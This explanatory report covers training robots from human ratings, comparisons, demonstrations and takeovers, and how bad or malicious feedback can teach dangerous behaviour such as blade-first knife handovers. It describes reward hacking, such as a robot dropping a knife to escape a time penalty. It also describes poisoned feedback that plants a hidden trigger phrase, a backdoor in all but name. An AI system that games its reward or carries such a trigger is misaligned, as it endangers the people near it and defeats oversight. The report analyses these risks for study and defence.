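# Training robots with human feedback, and the risk that trainers teach harmful behaviour

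## How a robot learns from a person's signals

Training a robot with human feedback means using people's reactions to its behaviour to change how it behaves later. A person can score an attempt, pick the better of two recordings, steer the robot's arm through the task, take over the controls when something goes wrong, or say what was wrong with the last try. A trainer is anyone whose signals enter the training, including paid raters, remote operators, ordinary users and the people who write the rating guidelines. Engineers use these signals because much of what people want from a robot is easy to recognise but hard to write down. However, training fits the robot to whatever signals it receives, so a trainer who rewards dangerous behaviour, by mistake or on purpose, can teach the robot to behave dangerously.

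Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for each try.

### States, actions, rewards and a knife

A person asks a kitchen robot for the knife it is holding. The robot can hand the knife over slowly and handle first (option A) or quickly and blade first (option B). Option A is harder than it might seem. *ContactHandover* (2024), a system for passing objects from robots to people, predicts where a person will want to hold the object, favours a grip that leaves that part free, and then turns that part towards the receiver. The turning step alone raised its average success rate from 51.1% to 68.5%.

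The state is the situation at one moment: where the arm is, which way the blade points, where the person's hand is. An action is the next small movement. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, and the reward is a number that arrives after each action. Training tries to make the total reward of an attempt, its return, as large as possible. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition:

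$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h} R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt of $H$ steps, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from there if it follows its policy. The value of an action in that state is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Because values include later rewards as well as the immediate one, a robot can learn to spend time turning a knife round even though the turning itself earns nothing.

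Suppose a designer writes the reward "hand over quickly" as minus 1 for every second until the knife leaves the gripper, with no discounting. If A takes six seconds and B takes two, then in the starting state, beginning to turn the knife has a value of −6 and pushing it straight forward has a value of −2, so training moves the policy towards B. The training has worked correctly, but the reward doesn't account for injury.

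A penalty of 10 for offering the blade lowers B's score to −12, so the robot prefers A, which still scores −6, but other bad behaviours score higher than both. Swinging the knife handle-first past the person's face in three seconds scores −3. Dropping it on the floor after one second scores −1, because the time penalty ends when the gripper is empty. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns a high reward through a loophole but misses the point of the task. Kaufmann and colleagues cite game-playing programs that quit early to avoid negative rewards, and they warn that the same flaw in a care robot could injure someone.

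Danger often lies in a combination of circumstances. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that a person standing nearby is harmless on their own, and so is a robot holding a knife; the risk depends on how the two are positioned relative to each other. Their caregiving robot uses explicit rules, including a minimum distance from people and a ban on pointing the blade at anyone. Such rules work for hazards that somebody foresaw and that the robot can measure. Much else about how a robot should behave depends on the household. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) argue that people's preferences about a robot's movements are hard to describe before anyone knows where the robot will work, so they cannot all be coded in advance.

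People can easily judge a handover but find it hard to specify what makes a good one. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, call writing a reward by hand "tedious and error-prone" and instead used feedback from the people receiving the object. A robot arm passed a 1.5-litre water bottle to a person, who then either scored the handover from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than the previous one. The program used these answers to build a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. It then used the model to adjust seven settings of the arm and hand, such as stiffness and grip. It made the first adjustment after 40 handovers and later ones after every ten. Over five training runs, the estimated score rose from 6.8 to about 8.

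The method worked, but only one object, a water bottle, and a small number of people were involved. Receivers who were moving strongly preferred faster handovers. That preference is sensible for water bottles, but a robot that applied the same learned reward to knives would again be following something close to "hand over quickly".

### What each signal carries and what it omits

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a trainer's signal as a choice from a set of options, and the learning program uses that choice to infer something about the reward. The trainer therefore cannot express anything outside the set. A rating is a choice among numbers, a comparison is a choice between two recorded attempts, and a demonstration is a choice among all the movements the person could have made.

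A rating shows how good an attempt was, and so how much better one attempt was than another. If a person scores attempt A at 8 and attempt B at 3, the program can use the difference of 5, but the scores don't show the reason for it. The person might have marked B down for the blade, the speed or the noise of the motor. Scores can also be inconsistent. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people calibrate such scores poorly, that raters differ from one another, and that the order of the examples affects the results. In the bottle experiment, the receivers mostly saved their numerical scores for very good or very bad handovers.

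*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes comparisons as a low-effort way for people to give feedback, and says the robot can pick the pairs whose answers will be most informative. But a comparison doesn't record how strong the preference is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one option is always worth 1 to the evaluator, while another is worth 10 but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as 0. The second option averages 4, yet it loses most comparisons. This can also favour dangerous behaviour. If a robot's behaviour looks brisk and pleasant in 95 recordings out of 100 and cuts someone in the other five, it can beat an alternative by 95 comparisons to 5, because a label that records a wound counts no more than one that records a slight delay.

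A second gap is that a preference label doesn't record the reason for the preference. In the knife example, A differs from B in both speed and orientation. A trainer who prefers A gives the same label whether the reason is the slower movement or the handle, and a reward model that learns to favour slowness will give a high reward to a blade offered slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues connect this kind of misattribution to how little information each comparison contains. More varied pairs would help, but only if someone thinks to record them.

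A demonstration gives far more information, since steering the arm through A records the whole movement and its timing. But it doesn't show the alternatives. If every demonstration is a perfect handle-first handover, the robot learns nothing about how bad a blade-first one would be. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations generally don't determine a unique reward, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Demonstrating is also difficult with a many-jointed arm because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the demonstrator has to get the position of the entire arm right at every moment.

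Users of two research robots, PR2 and Baxter, only had to improve slightly on the movement the robot proposed, either by choosing a better one from a ranked list or by moving a single point on the path. In one case, the planned path took a knife too close to a flower, and the user moved that point away. Users first watched the proposals in a simulator, which was a sensible precaution because an untrained robot's first proposals can be very bad.

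An intervention is a takeover while the robot is acting. For example, the trainer sees the blade swinging round, grabs the controls and finishes the handover properly. The takeover shows that something just before it was wrong and what the robot should do instead, and Kaufmann and colleagues report methods that use either piece of information. They reserve "correction" for a fix made after the attempt, when the program has both the original and the improved version. An intervention cuts the original attempt short, so nobody finds out whether the robot would have turned the handle in time. Trainers may also intervene at the wrong moment. *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect takeovers, starts from the observation that tiredness and the high rate of control decisions make people intervene inconsistently. If the trainer reacts half a second late, the record includes half a second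 of dangerous movement that the trainer appears to have accepted.

Unlike the other signals, a verbal correction such as "Turn the handle towards me" gives the reason, and it can apply to scissors as well as knives. But it leaves out quantities, such as how slow "slower" is, and something has to translate the words into a reward or a movement. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two projects in which a language model does this by rewriting the reward as program code after each round of comments. Casper and colleagues consider the translation hard because people speak loosely and usage varies a lot between cultures.

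### Three ways of training on these signals

Definitions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) vary in breadth. Kaufmann and colleagues include corrections and comments as well as comparisons. The narrower sense, which matches the definition Casper and colleagues use, has three steps: collecting human judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training a policy to score well on that model. The trainers don't have to be present while the robot practises. For example, they might label knife handovers one day, and the robot might train with the resulting reward model all week.

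Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a broader category and does not always include a model of human judgement. A person watches the robot practise and steps in to take control. *GAINS* records at every moment whether the person or the policy has control. Some methods use each takeover only as a negative reward.

Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the actions in demonstrations, without using a reward, much as one might train a program to label photographs. If a tenth of the demonstrated handovers are blade first, a policy that copies them faithfully will sometimes hand over the tool blade first too.

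The training method affects how a bad signal can lead to harm. In behaviour cloning, the policy learns to imitate the bad action directly. In narrow RLHF, the signal first shapes the reward model, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever that model scores highly, which can include movements that no trainer ever saw. If raters slightly prefer faster movement, for example, the robot can end up moving faster than any of them would have liked.

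### A bad command and a bad lesson

People also use "bad instruction" to mean a bad order. *LEASH* (2026), a study of robot safety, includes a test in which the user tells the robot to put a knife down close to the user's own right hand. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) includes both ordinary commands about putting a knife in its block and hostile ones such as "put the knife in the human hand". A robot should handle such commands well, but they are inputs to its policy. Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. Obeying or refusing a command does not change the robot's policy.

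A training signal changes the robot's policy. Suppose a trainer spends an afternoon marking blade-first handovers of a knife as better than handle-first ones. A month later, somebody else asks for the knife and the robot hands it over blade first. That request was harmless, so a filter on commands would not have caught the problem. In this report, harmful feedback means a training signal that teaches harmful behaviour, as opposed to a harmful command.

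A person's words are a training signal if they change the robot's policy or the reward model behind it. "Faster, never mind the handle" is a command if the robot acts on it once, and a training signal if the manufacturer stores the exchange and trains on it. Memory falls between the two. In one two-round task in *LEASH*, the user starts by mentioning an allergy to pears, and a robot could keep that fact in its notes for the next round without any training.

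### Where harmful feedback comes from

A label in the data that marks B as preferred to A could have at least four causes, and it would look the same whichever one produced it.

A person's feedback may be wrong by accident, in which case it is called noisy. Raters get tired or bored, and Casper and colleagues note that payment per example gives them a reason to hurry. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) simulates one teacher who errs mainly when two attempts are nearly equal, and another whose labels flip at random 10% or 15% of the time, however easy the comparison. The second teacher produces labels that no reward function can explain. Combining labels from several raters reduces the effect of independent errors. If three raters each err 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

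Averaging ratings does not remove a bias that the raters share. They may all prefer a fast handover, or judge a recording by how it ends. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) imitates the second tendency with a simulated teacher who gives more weight to later moments. Such a teacher could approve of a handover in which the blade pointed at someone's chest until the last half-second. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models mistakes that depend on features of the behaviour itself, but does not establish how often non-expert trainers make them. This matters because data-cleaning methods designed for random mistakes may not suit mistakes that follow a pattern.

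People can want different things from a robot without any of them being wrong. A cook with dry hands and a steady grip may want the knife quickly, while someone with a tremor may want it slowly or prefer it laid on the counter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the general point that some tasks have no single correct preference. Disagreement is also common. In the language-model projects that Casper and colleagues reviewed, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat these differences as noise and learn the majority's preference, so if most people prefer a quick handover, the robot will also hand the knife quickly to the person with the tremor.

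The last source is malice, since a trainer may choose B in order to make the robot dangerous. Feedback that is wrong on purpose is called poisoned. A careful attacker need not choose B every time. Casper and colleagues describe an evaluator who rewards harmful behaviour only when a certain phrase appears, so that the system behaves well until someone uses the phrase. Writing about language models in 2023, they thought it unclear how feasible such attacks on human feedback were.

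## Where human feedback stands among robot training methods

How far a bad trainer can mislead a robot depends on how much of its training relies on people. The claim that RLHF is the leading way to train robots doesn't fit the evidence from 2025 and 2026 if RLHF means using a reward model fitted to human judgements. If it means using any signal from a person, the claim is close to true for robots that handle objects, mostly because they learn by copying people, but much less true for teaching robots to walk.

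### How the claim arose

The comparison method that made RLHF famous started with simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between short clips to train them, along with game-playing programs. Other researchers applied the method to language models, where it became standard. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for following instructions. *OHP-RL* (2026), a method for training robots to handle objects, cites all three papers.

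Since then, robotics researchers have borrowed from language models. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, trace preference training for VLAs back to RLHF in language models. They say recent research has explored it, whereas most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning has significantly improved language models, but describes deciding where a VLA's rewards should come from as a fundamental challenge. Robot developers mostly do not follow the language-model recipe, although it is reasonable to guess that they do.

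### Copying people's movements

Developers usually build a VLA in stages. They start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on recordings of robots doing tasks. A company that wants a robot for a particular job then fine-tunes the model again on demonstrations of that job. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) expect most developers to adapt an existing model like this instead of training one from scratch. Some teams add reinforcement learning as a final stage.

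The robot recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains the procedure. The operator moves a set of controls linked to the robot while the system records the camera images and the robot's own state. During training, the model receives the data from one moment and predicts the next movement. The program compares this prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Li and colleagues give a formula for the error that training minimises. For $N$ demonstrations it comes to

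$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t},\, c_i\big)$$

Demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ steps and comes with an instruction $c_i$. The operator's action at step $t$ is $a_{i,t}$, and $x_{i,t}$ is everything the robot had observed by then. The error falls as the policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives a higher probability to the operator's actions. The formula does not measure the quality of those actions, which depends on the operator and on whoever decides which recordings to keep.

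Fernando Flores, an operator interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley teaching humanoids* (2026), can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. When he spills, he deletes the recording, which keeps spills out of the training data but also removes any examples of what to do after one. His employer, Encord, sells the recordings to robot makers. Tutor Intelligence, another American company, uses 100 robots to collect training data, with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines. China has more than 40 state-owned sites for collecting such data. A robot's eventual owner, and perhaps even its manufacturer, may therefore never have met the people who trained it.

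This data is expensive, although the price is falling. Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) cites an industry report that put the full cost of an hour of teleoperated data at roughly $340 in early 2024 and $118 by March 2026. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour, but that is a sale price, not a production cost. A company trying out a robot needs 300 to 1,200 demonstrations, and Tech Times puts the low end of a workable budget for them at $50,000 to $150,000. Potter believes only a fraction of what operators record is useful, so a usable hour may cost much more than a recorded one.

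There also isn't much of this data. In 2022, Google's engineers ran 13 robots for 17 months to collect 130,000 recordings for a model called RT-1. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. At $118 an hour, recording it again would cost about $413,000, a tiny fraction of the more than $6 billion the industry raised for humanoid robots in 2025. The shortage looks severe mainly because some people in the field think robots will need vastly more data. An executive at Micro1, which sells such data, told Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, that the field probably needs "billions of hours", but nobody has shown that this number is right.

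Micro1 pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film themselves doing chores, and they send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Even at that rate, collecting one billion hours would take about 520 years. Video is cheaper than teleoperation because it doesn't need a robot, but it doesn't record how hard the person gripped or pushed. Kawaharazuka and colleagues add that it usually lacks a record of actions a robot could copy, and that translating human movement into robot movement is hard. The founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of the footage he receives is usable. Still, video can work well on a small scale. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that its HumanEgo system succeeded 92.5% of the time on four tasks after 30 minutes of human demonstrations for each, and outperformed training on teleoperated data collected over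 the same amount of time by 41%.

A developer would choose cloning for a task such as folding clothes, which a person can do through the robot's controls but nobody can easily simulate or write a reward for. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same routine at several companies that use its models. They collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One of them, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of machine parts after four days of this. Besides steering the robot, people judge its behaviour when they choose the next recordings, which is feedback in a loose sense, although no reward is involved. Physical Intelligence sells access to these models, so it has a strong incentive to show the quick successes.

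Ratings can also be used in cloning without becoming rewards. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on both good and bad recordings, including failures. People scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake. These labels went into the model's prompt alongside the instruction, so the model learned which movements go with high or low scores. In use, the operator asks for high quality and no mistakes. On tasks such as making espresso, the model matched specialist versions that the company had tuned with reinforcement learning. Wrong ratings would still affect the robot's behaviour, since a rater who gives a 5 to blade-first handovers would make the robot more likely to perform them when asked for high quality.

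### Walking in simulation

Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which nobody rated the robot. The company ran thousands of virtual copies of its Figure 02 humanoid robot in a physics simulator, each with slightly different physical properties. A single policy controlled all the copies as they practised on varied ground, where they tripped, slipped and were shoved. In a few hours, the company collected the equivalent of years of practice.

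A program calculated the reward, giving credit for matching the intended speed, saving power and coping with disturbances. These terms alone could have produced an efficient but odd-looking walk, so the engineers also rewarded the robot for imitating recorded patterns of human walking, with the heel landing first and the arms swinging in time with the legs. Figure then loaded the policy onto real robots without further training. A fast control loop on each robot corrected for motors that behaved differently from the simulated ones, and ten robots walked under the same policy. This account comes from a company announcement that gives no rate of falls, so it is better evidence of how Figure trains its robots than of how reliably they walk.

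People were still involved, but earlier. Engineers decided what to reward, and the walking patterns came from human movement. If the engineers had weighted speed too heavily, the robot would have learned to hurry, just as it would from a rater who favoured speed. But a colleague can inspect the engineers' preferences in a few lines of code, whereas a rater's bias may be spread over thousands of labels.

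Figure's approach is typical for walking. Understanding AI reports that "basically every" company making a humanoid robot teaches it to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Once a developer has built the simulator, data costs almost nothing, and a virtual robot can fall repeatedly without damage. This method suits tasks where a program can measure success and the simulator gets the relevant physics right.

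Handling objects often meets neither condition. Understanding AI describes a 2017 project in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded the robot only for finishing the job, it never learned, because random movements almost never drive in a nail and so there was nothing to reinforce. They then added rewards for intermediate steps, and the robot learned in 50 hours but used an awkward technique. Its grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, because the simulator didn't model friction accurately. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned in about six hours and hammered better.

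Some researchers think more variety in simulation will close this gap. A group at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice across 94,200 simulated scenes, and the resulting policy could put a real apple on a real plate. But the group used only rigid and hinged objects and left cloth, rope, food and liquids for later. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation.

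### Practice on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π\*0.6* that a policy trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, and that its small errors build up during a task. They therefore let the robot practise after imitation training.

They started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. At the March 2026 rate, every ten thousand hours of that would cost about $1.2 million. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the target task and let it try the task on a real robot. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an expert took over to correct a mistake. The reward at step $t$ was

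$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt ends here in success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the attempt ends here in failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The program used these predictions to estimate whether each action had left the robot better or worse placed than expected, and marked it as positive or negative. The policy trained on all the recordings with these marks attached. When the robot works, the program asks it for positive actions only.

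This reward is close to the "hand over quickly" rule from the knife example, plus a heavy penalty for failure. The penalty removes the incentive to drop the knife, provided that the labeller counts a drop as a failure. But a blade-first handover that the labeller accepts as a success earns more reward than a slower handle-first one. Nothing else in the formula distinguishes the two, so the robot's safety depends heavily on what people count as success.

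The practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and cut its failure rate roughly in half. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. The company ran these tests itself, but they involved long, fiddly jobs on real machines and compared the results with those of the same family of models before practice.

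Other groups get their rewards from other sources. *TEMPO* (2026), which also deals with training VLAs after cloning, lists projects that use a learned measure of progress, a simple signal of success or failure, or checks by a simulator. A person can supply the success signal, but so can a sensor if the task has a clear end state, such as a plug sitting in its socket. A developer would choose practice on real robots when the cloned policy already succeeds some of the time but is too slow or unreliable to be useful. This practice takes robot time and supervision, and it causes breakages. Li and colleagues point out that collecting rewards from physical attempts is expensive, and that a robot trying out bad actions can do physical damage, unlike a language model producing bad text.

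### The claim under each reading

RLHF in the narrow sense is not the leading way to train robots. Ai and colleagues write that general-purpose robot policies are "most often trained on robot demonstration data", which agrees with Li and colleagues' account of VLAs. Walking is mostly trained with programmed rewards. Some robotics projects do use narrow RLHF, but often on a small scale. In one experiment, *Residual Reward Models* used five volunteers and 400 comparisons to teach a single task, opening a window. The volunteers judged animations. Amin and colleagues mention another project that used human preferences to train a VLA to pick up and place objects.

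Amin and colleagues' own system is the hardest case to classify. They describe it as learning from "human reward feedback", and its value function is a network trained on human judgements, much like a reward model. But the network predicts how long the robot will take to succeed, not how highly people would rate its behaviour, and nobody compares attempts. Someone could reasonably count the system as RLHF, but the human rewards would still only add to a far larger body of demonstrations, so the case doesn't support the claim.

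The time needed to collect comparisons explains part of the difference from language models. A language model can write two answers for a rater in seconds, while Amin and colleagues allowed their robot up to ten minutes to assemble a cardboard box. If 400 comparisons each used two new attempts of that length, they would take about 133 hours on one robot, and each comparison would show only which attempt was better. Using short clips or reusing each attempt in several comparisons would reduce the time. But a success label needs only one attempt, and a demonstration shows the robot what to do at every step, so it's not surprising that developers prefer labels and demonstrations.

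In the wide sense, the claim holds up much better for robots that handle objects. People steer the demonstrations, decide which ones to delete, label successes and take over when the robot goes wrong. Whether all of this counts as "feedback" depends partly on the definition. A demonstration usually comes before the robot has done anything, so it isn't a reaction to the robot's behaviour. If only reactions count, human feedback mostly refines what robots have already learned by copying. A definition that included every human contribution, even the reward code for Figure's walking controller, would cover almost every method and make the claim much less informative.

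For most VLAs, demonstrations are the largest source of human signals that could teach harmful behaviour, so a company that checked only its preference labels for harmful feedback would miss that source.

All of this evidence concerns how researchers and companies describe their methods. Measuring which method leads in use would require a count of working robots by training method. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), reports that factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, and that manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots. Those headline figures don't separate robots that learned their movements from those that follow an engineer's program, or show what share learned from demonstrations, programmed rewards or human ratings.

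## Training a robot from ratings and comparisons

People can often judge how well a robot does a task even when they can't perform it well through the robot's controls. For example, anyone can see whether a one-legged robot landed a backflip upright, though hardly anyone could steer it through one. Copying demonstrations is little help with such tasks, but developers can train the robot on people's ratings and comparisons instead.

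### Rating a robot while it acts

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the robot and presses one button for good behaviour and another for bad. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method called TAMER on this idea. TAMER learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the rating a trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$. At each step, the program picks the action with the highest prediction:

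$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s_t, a)$$

When a rating arrives, the program adjusts $\hat{H}$ to shrink the difference between the predicted rating and the actual one. If the trainer presses nothing, $\hat{H}$ stays as it is, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Each "bad" press lowers the action's predicted rating. After enough of them, another action has the highest predicted rating and the robot tries that instead, so it needs no separate rule for exploring.

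Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up later rewards, but TAMER uses only the predicted rating of the next action. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because an attentive trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who sees a robot begin to turn a knife round can press "good" straight away because they know where the movement leads, so the robot doesn't have to work out from a reward several seconds later that the turn was worthwhile. This makes learning fast, but if the trainer fails to foresee a danger, the method has no other source of information about it. Knox and Stone point out that the trainer alone defines the best behaviour and could teach the program anything its model can represent.

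Trainers also need time to react. When a robot acts many times a second, a rating could refer to any of several recent actions, so TAMER divides it among them according to how likely each reaction delay is. In one experiment, it spread each rating evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris and on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program. Tetris trainers were allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session. By their third game, the programs trained by nine people were clearing about 66 lines on average, while the other learning programs in the comparison had cleared about five or fewer. The best of the other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. On the car task, a well-tuned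 reinforcement learner caught up after about five attempts. The ratings therefore helped most at the start, when a real robot is most likely to break something.

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed score for an action, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's ratings also depend on how the learner has been behaving. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The trainers learned beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good at this, and watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. On average, trainers praised the first step of that route if it was an improvement for their dog and criticised it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave it an average of 9.8 if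 their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH for ratings of this kind. It interprets a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the robot's current behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of the state under the current policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of the action in that state. Suppose that offering a knife blade first has a value of −12, offering it sideways −8 and offering it handle first −6. While the robot nearly always offers the blade first, the state has a value of about −12, so the sideways handover has an advantage of +4 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always offers the handle first, the state has a value of about −6, so the same sideways handover has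 an advantage of −2 and deserves criticism.

After each rating, COACH changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha_t\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\, \frac{f_{t+1}}{\pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)}$$

The rating is $f_{t+1}$, and $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely, so a positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by the action's current probability stops the robot from favouring common actions just because it tries them more often. If the ratings match the advantage, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Real trainers can only approximate the advantage, because they have to judge what the robot usually does by watching it.

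The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the program chose to drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller to give ratings of +1, +4 or −1. The program applied each rating to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to older ones. A rating of +4 affected much older actions than the other ratings did.

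The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer took to check the result. It followed a pink ball, kept a set distance from the ball by approaching and backing away, hid from the ball, went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and drove to the cylinder. To teach the last behaviour, the trainer used a lure, a technique borrowed from animal training. They had already taught the robot to follow the ball, so they used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave a +4 for the whole sequence.

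TAMER learned only the three behaviours that involved the ball alone, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In a test designed to show why, the trainer first gave many quick rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then taught the robot to drive forwards when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once. The single reward had lowered TAMER's score for staying still, whereas in COACH any positive rating strengthens the action.

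The trainer was one of the paper's authors, and the researchers had designed the image processing around the two coloured objects. The experiment is good evidence that COACH can run on a real robot, but it gives little indication of how well an ordinary owner would do. Ratings that depend on the robot's current behaviour can also go out of date. If a manufacturer saved the early praise for offering a knife sideways and used it to train a robot that already offered the handle, that robot would get worse.

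### Turning comparisons into a reward

TAMER and COACH need someone to watch while the robot learns, which is impractical when learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short recordings. They fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to score practice that nobody watched.

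To train a robot to hand over a knife, the program would record some attempts, show them to trainers two at a time, and fit the reward model to the trainers' choices. The robot then practises, usually in simulation, while the model scores every step. Practice produces new kinds of handover, so the program shows trainers pairs of those, refits the model and repeats the process.

To fit the model, the program needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

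$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

$P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a trainer prefers A to B, and $R(A)$ is the total predicted reward across all the steps in recording A. If the handle-first handover has a reward of 2 and the blade-first one has 0, the probability that the trainer prefers the handle-first one is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 100 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

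Training the reward model means making its predictions fit the trainers' answers. The program minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \Big]$$

where the label $y$ is 1 if the trainer chose A and 0 if they chose B. With rewards of 2 and 0, a trainer who chooses the handle adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who chooses the blade adds 2.13. The pull on the rewards is proportional to the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.12 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the surprising one. A surprising label therefore pulls about seven times as hard. This helps when the reward model is wrong, but it also gives a mistaken label more influence than a correct one that the model already predicts.

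If 88 out of 100 trainers prefer the handle, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by about 2. The gap therefore reflects the share of trainers who prefer the handle, not how badly the blade could hurt someone.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, however far apart the rewards are, and so limits how much one careless answer about an obvious pair can add to the loss.

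Trainers judge a whole recording, but the reward model has to score each step. It can learn which steps matter if enough recordings share some steps and differ in others. For example, if trainers consistently prefer handovers that end with the handle towards the person, whatever the speed, the model will assign the reward to the steps that turn the handle.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues applied this method to eight simulated robot tasks. For most of them, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds over each answer. At that pace, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks without receiving the programmed reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers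 computed from the true reward to equally efficient. The exception was the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was upright.

The backflip had no programmed reward to match. The researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips themselves in less than an hour, and the simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. People had trained machines from comparisons before, but mostly on much simpler systems or with features that engineers chose by hand. This method handled robots with dozens of joint movements, and people judged less than 1% of what the robots did.

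*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) reports that the comparison method produced only one backflip in a test with 350 labels. The researchers who ran the test had a rival method to promote, but the result suggests that cutting the labels by more than half can leave a robot far short of repeated flips.

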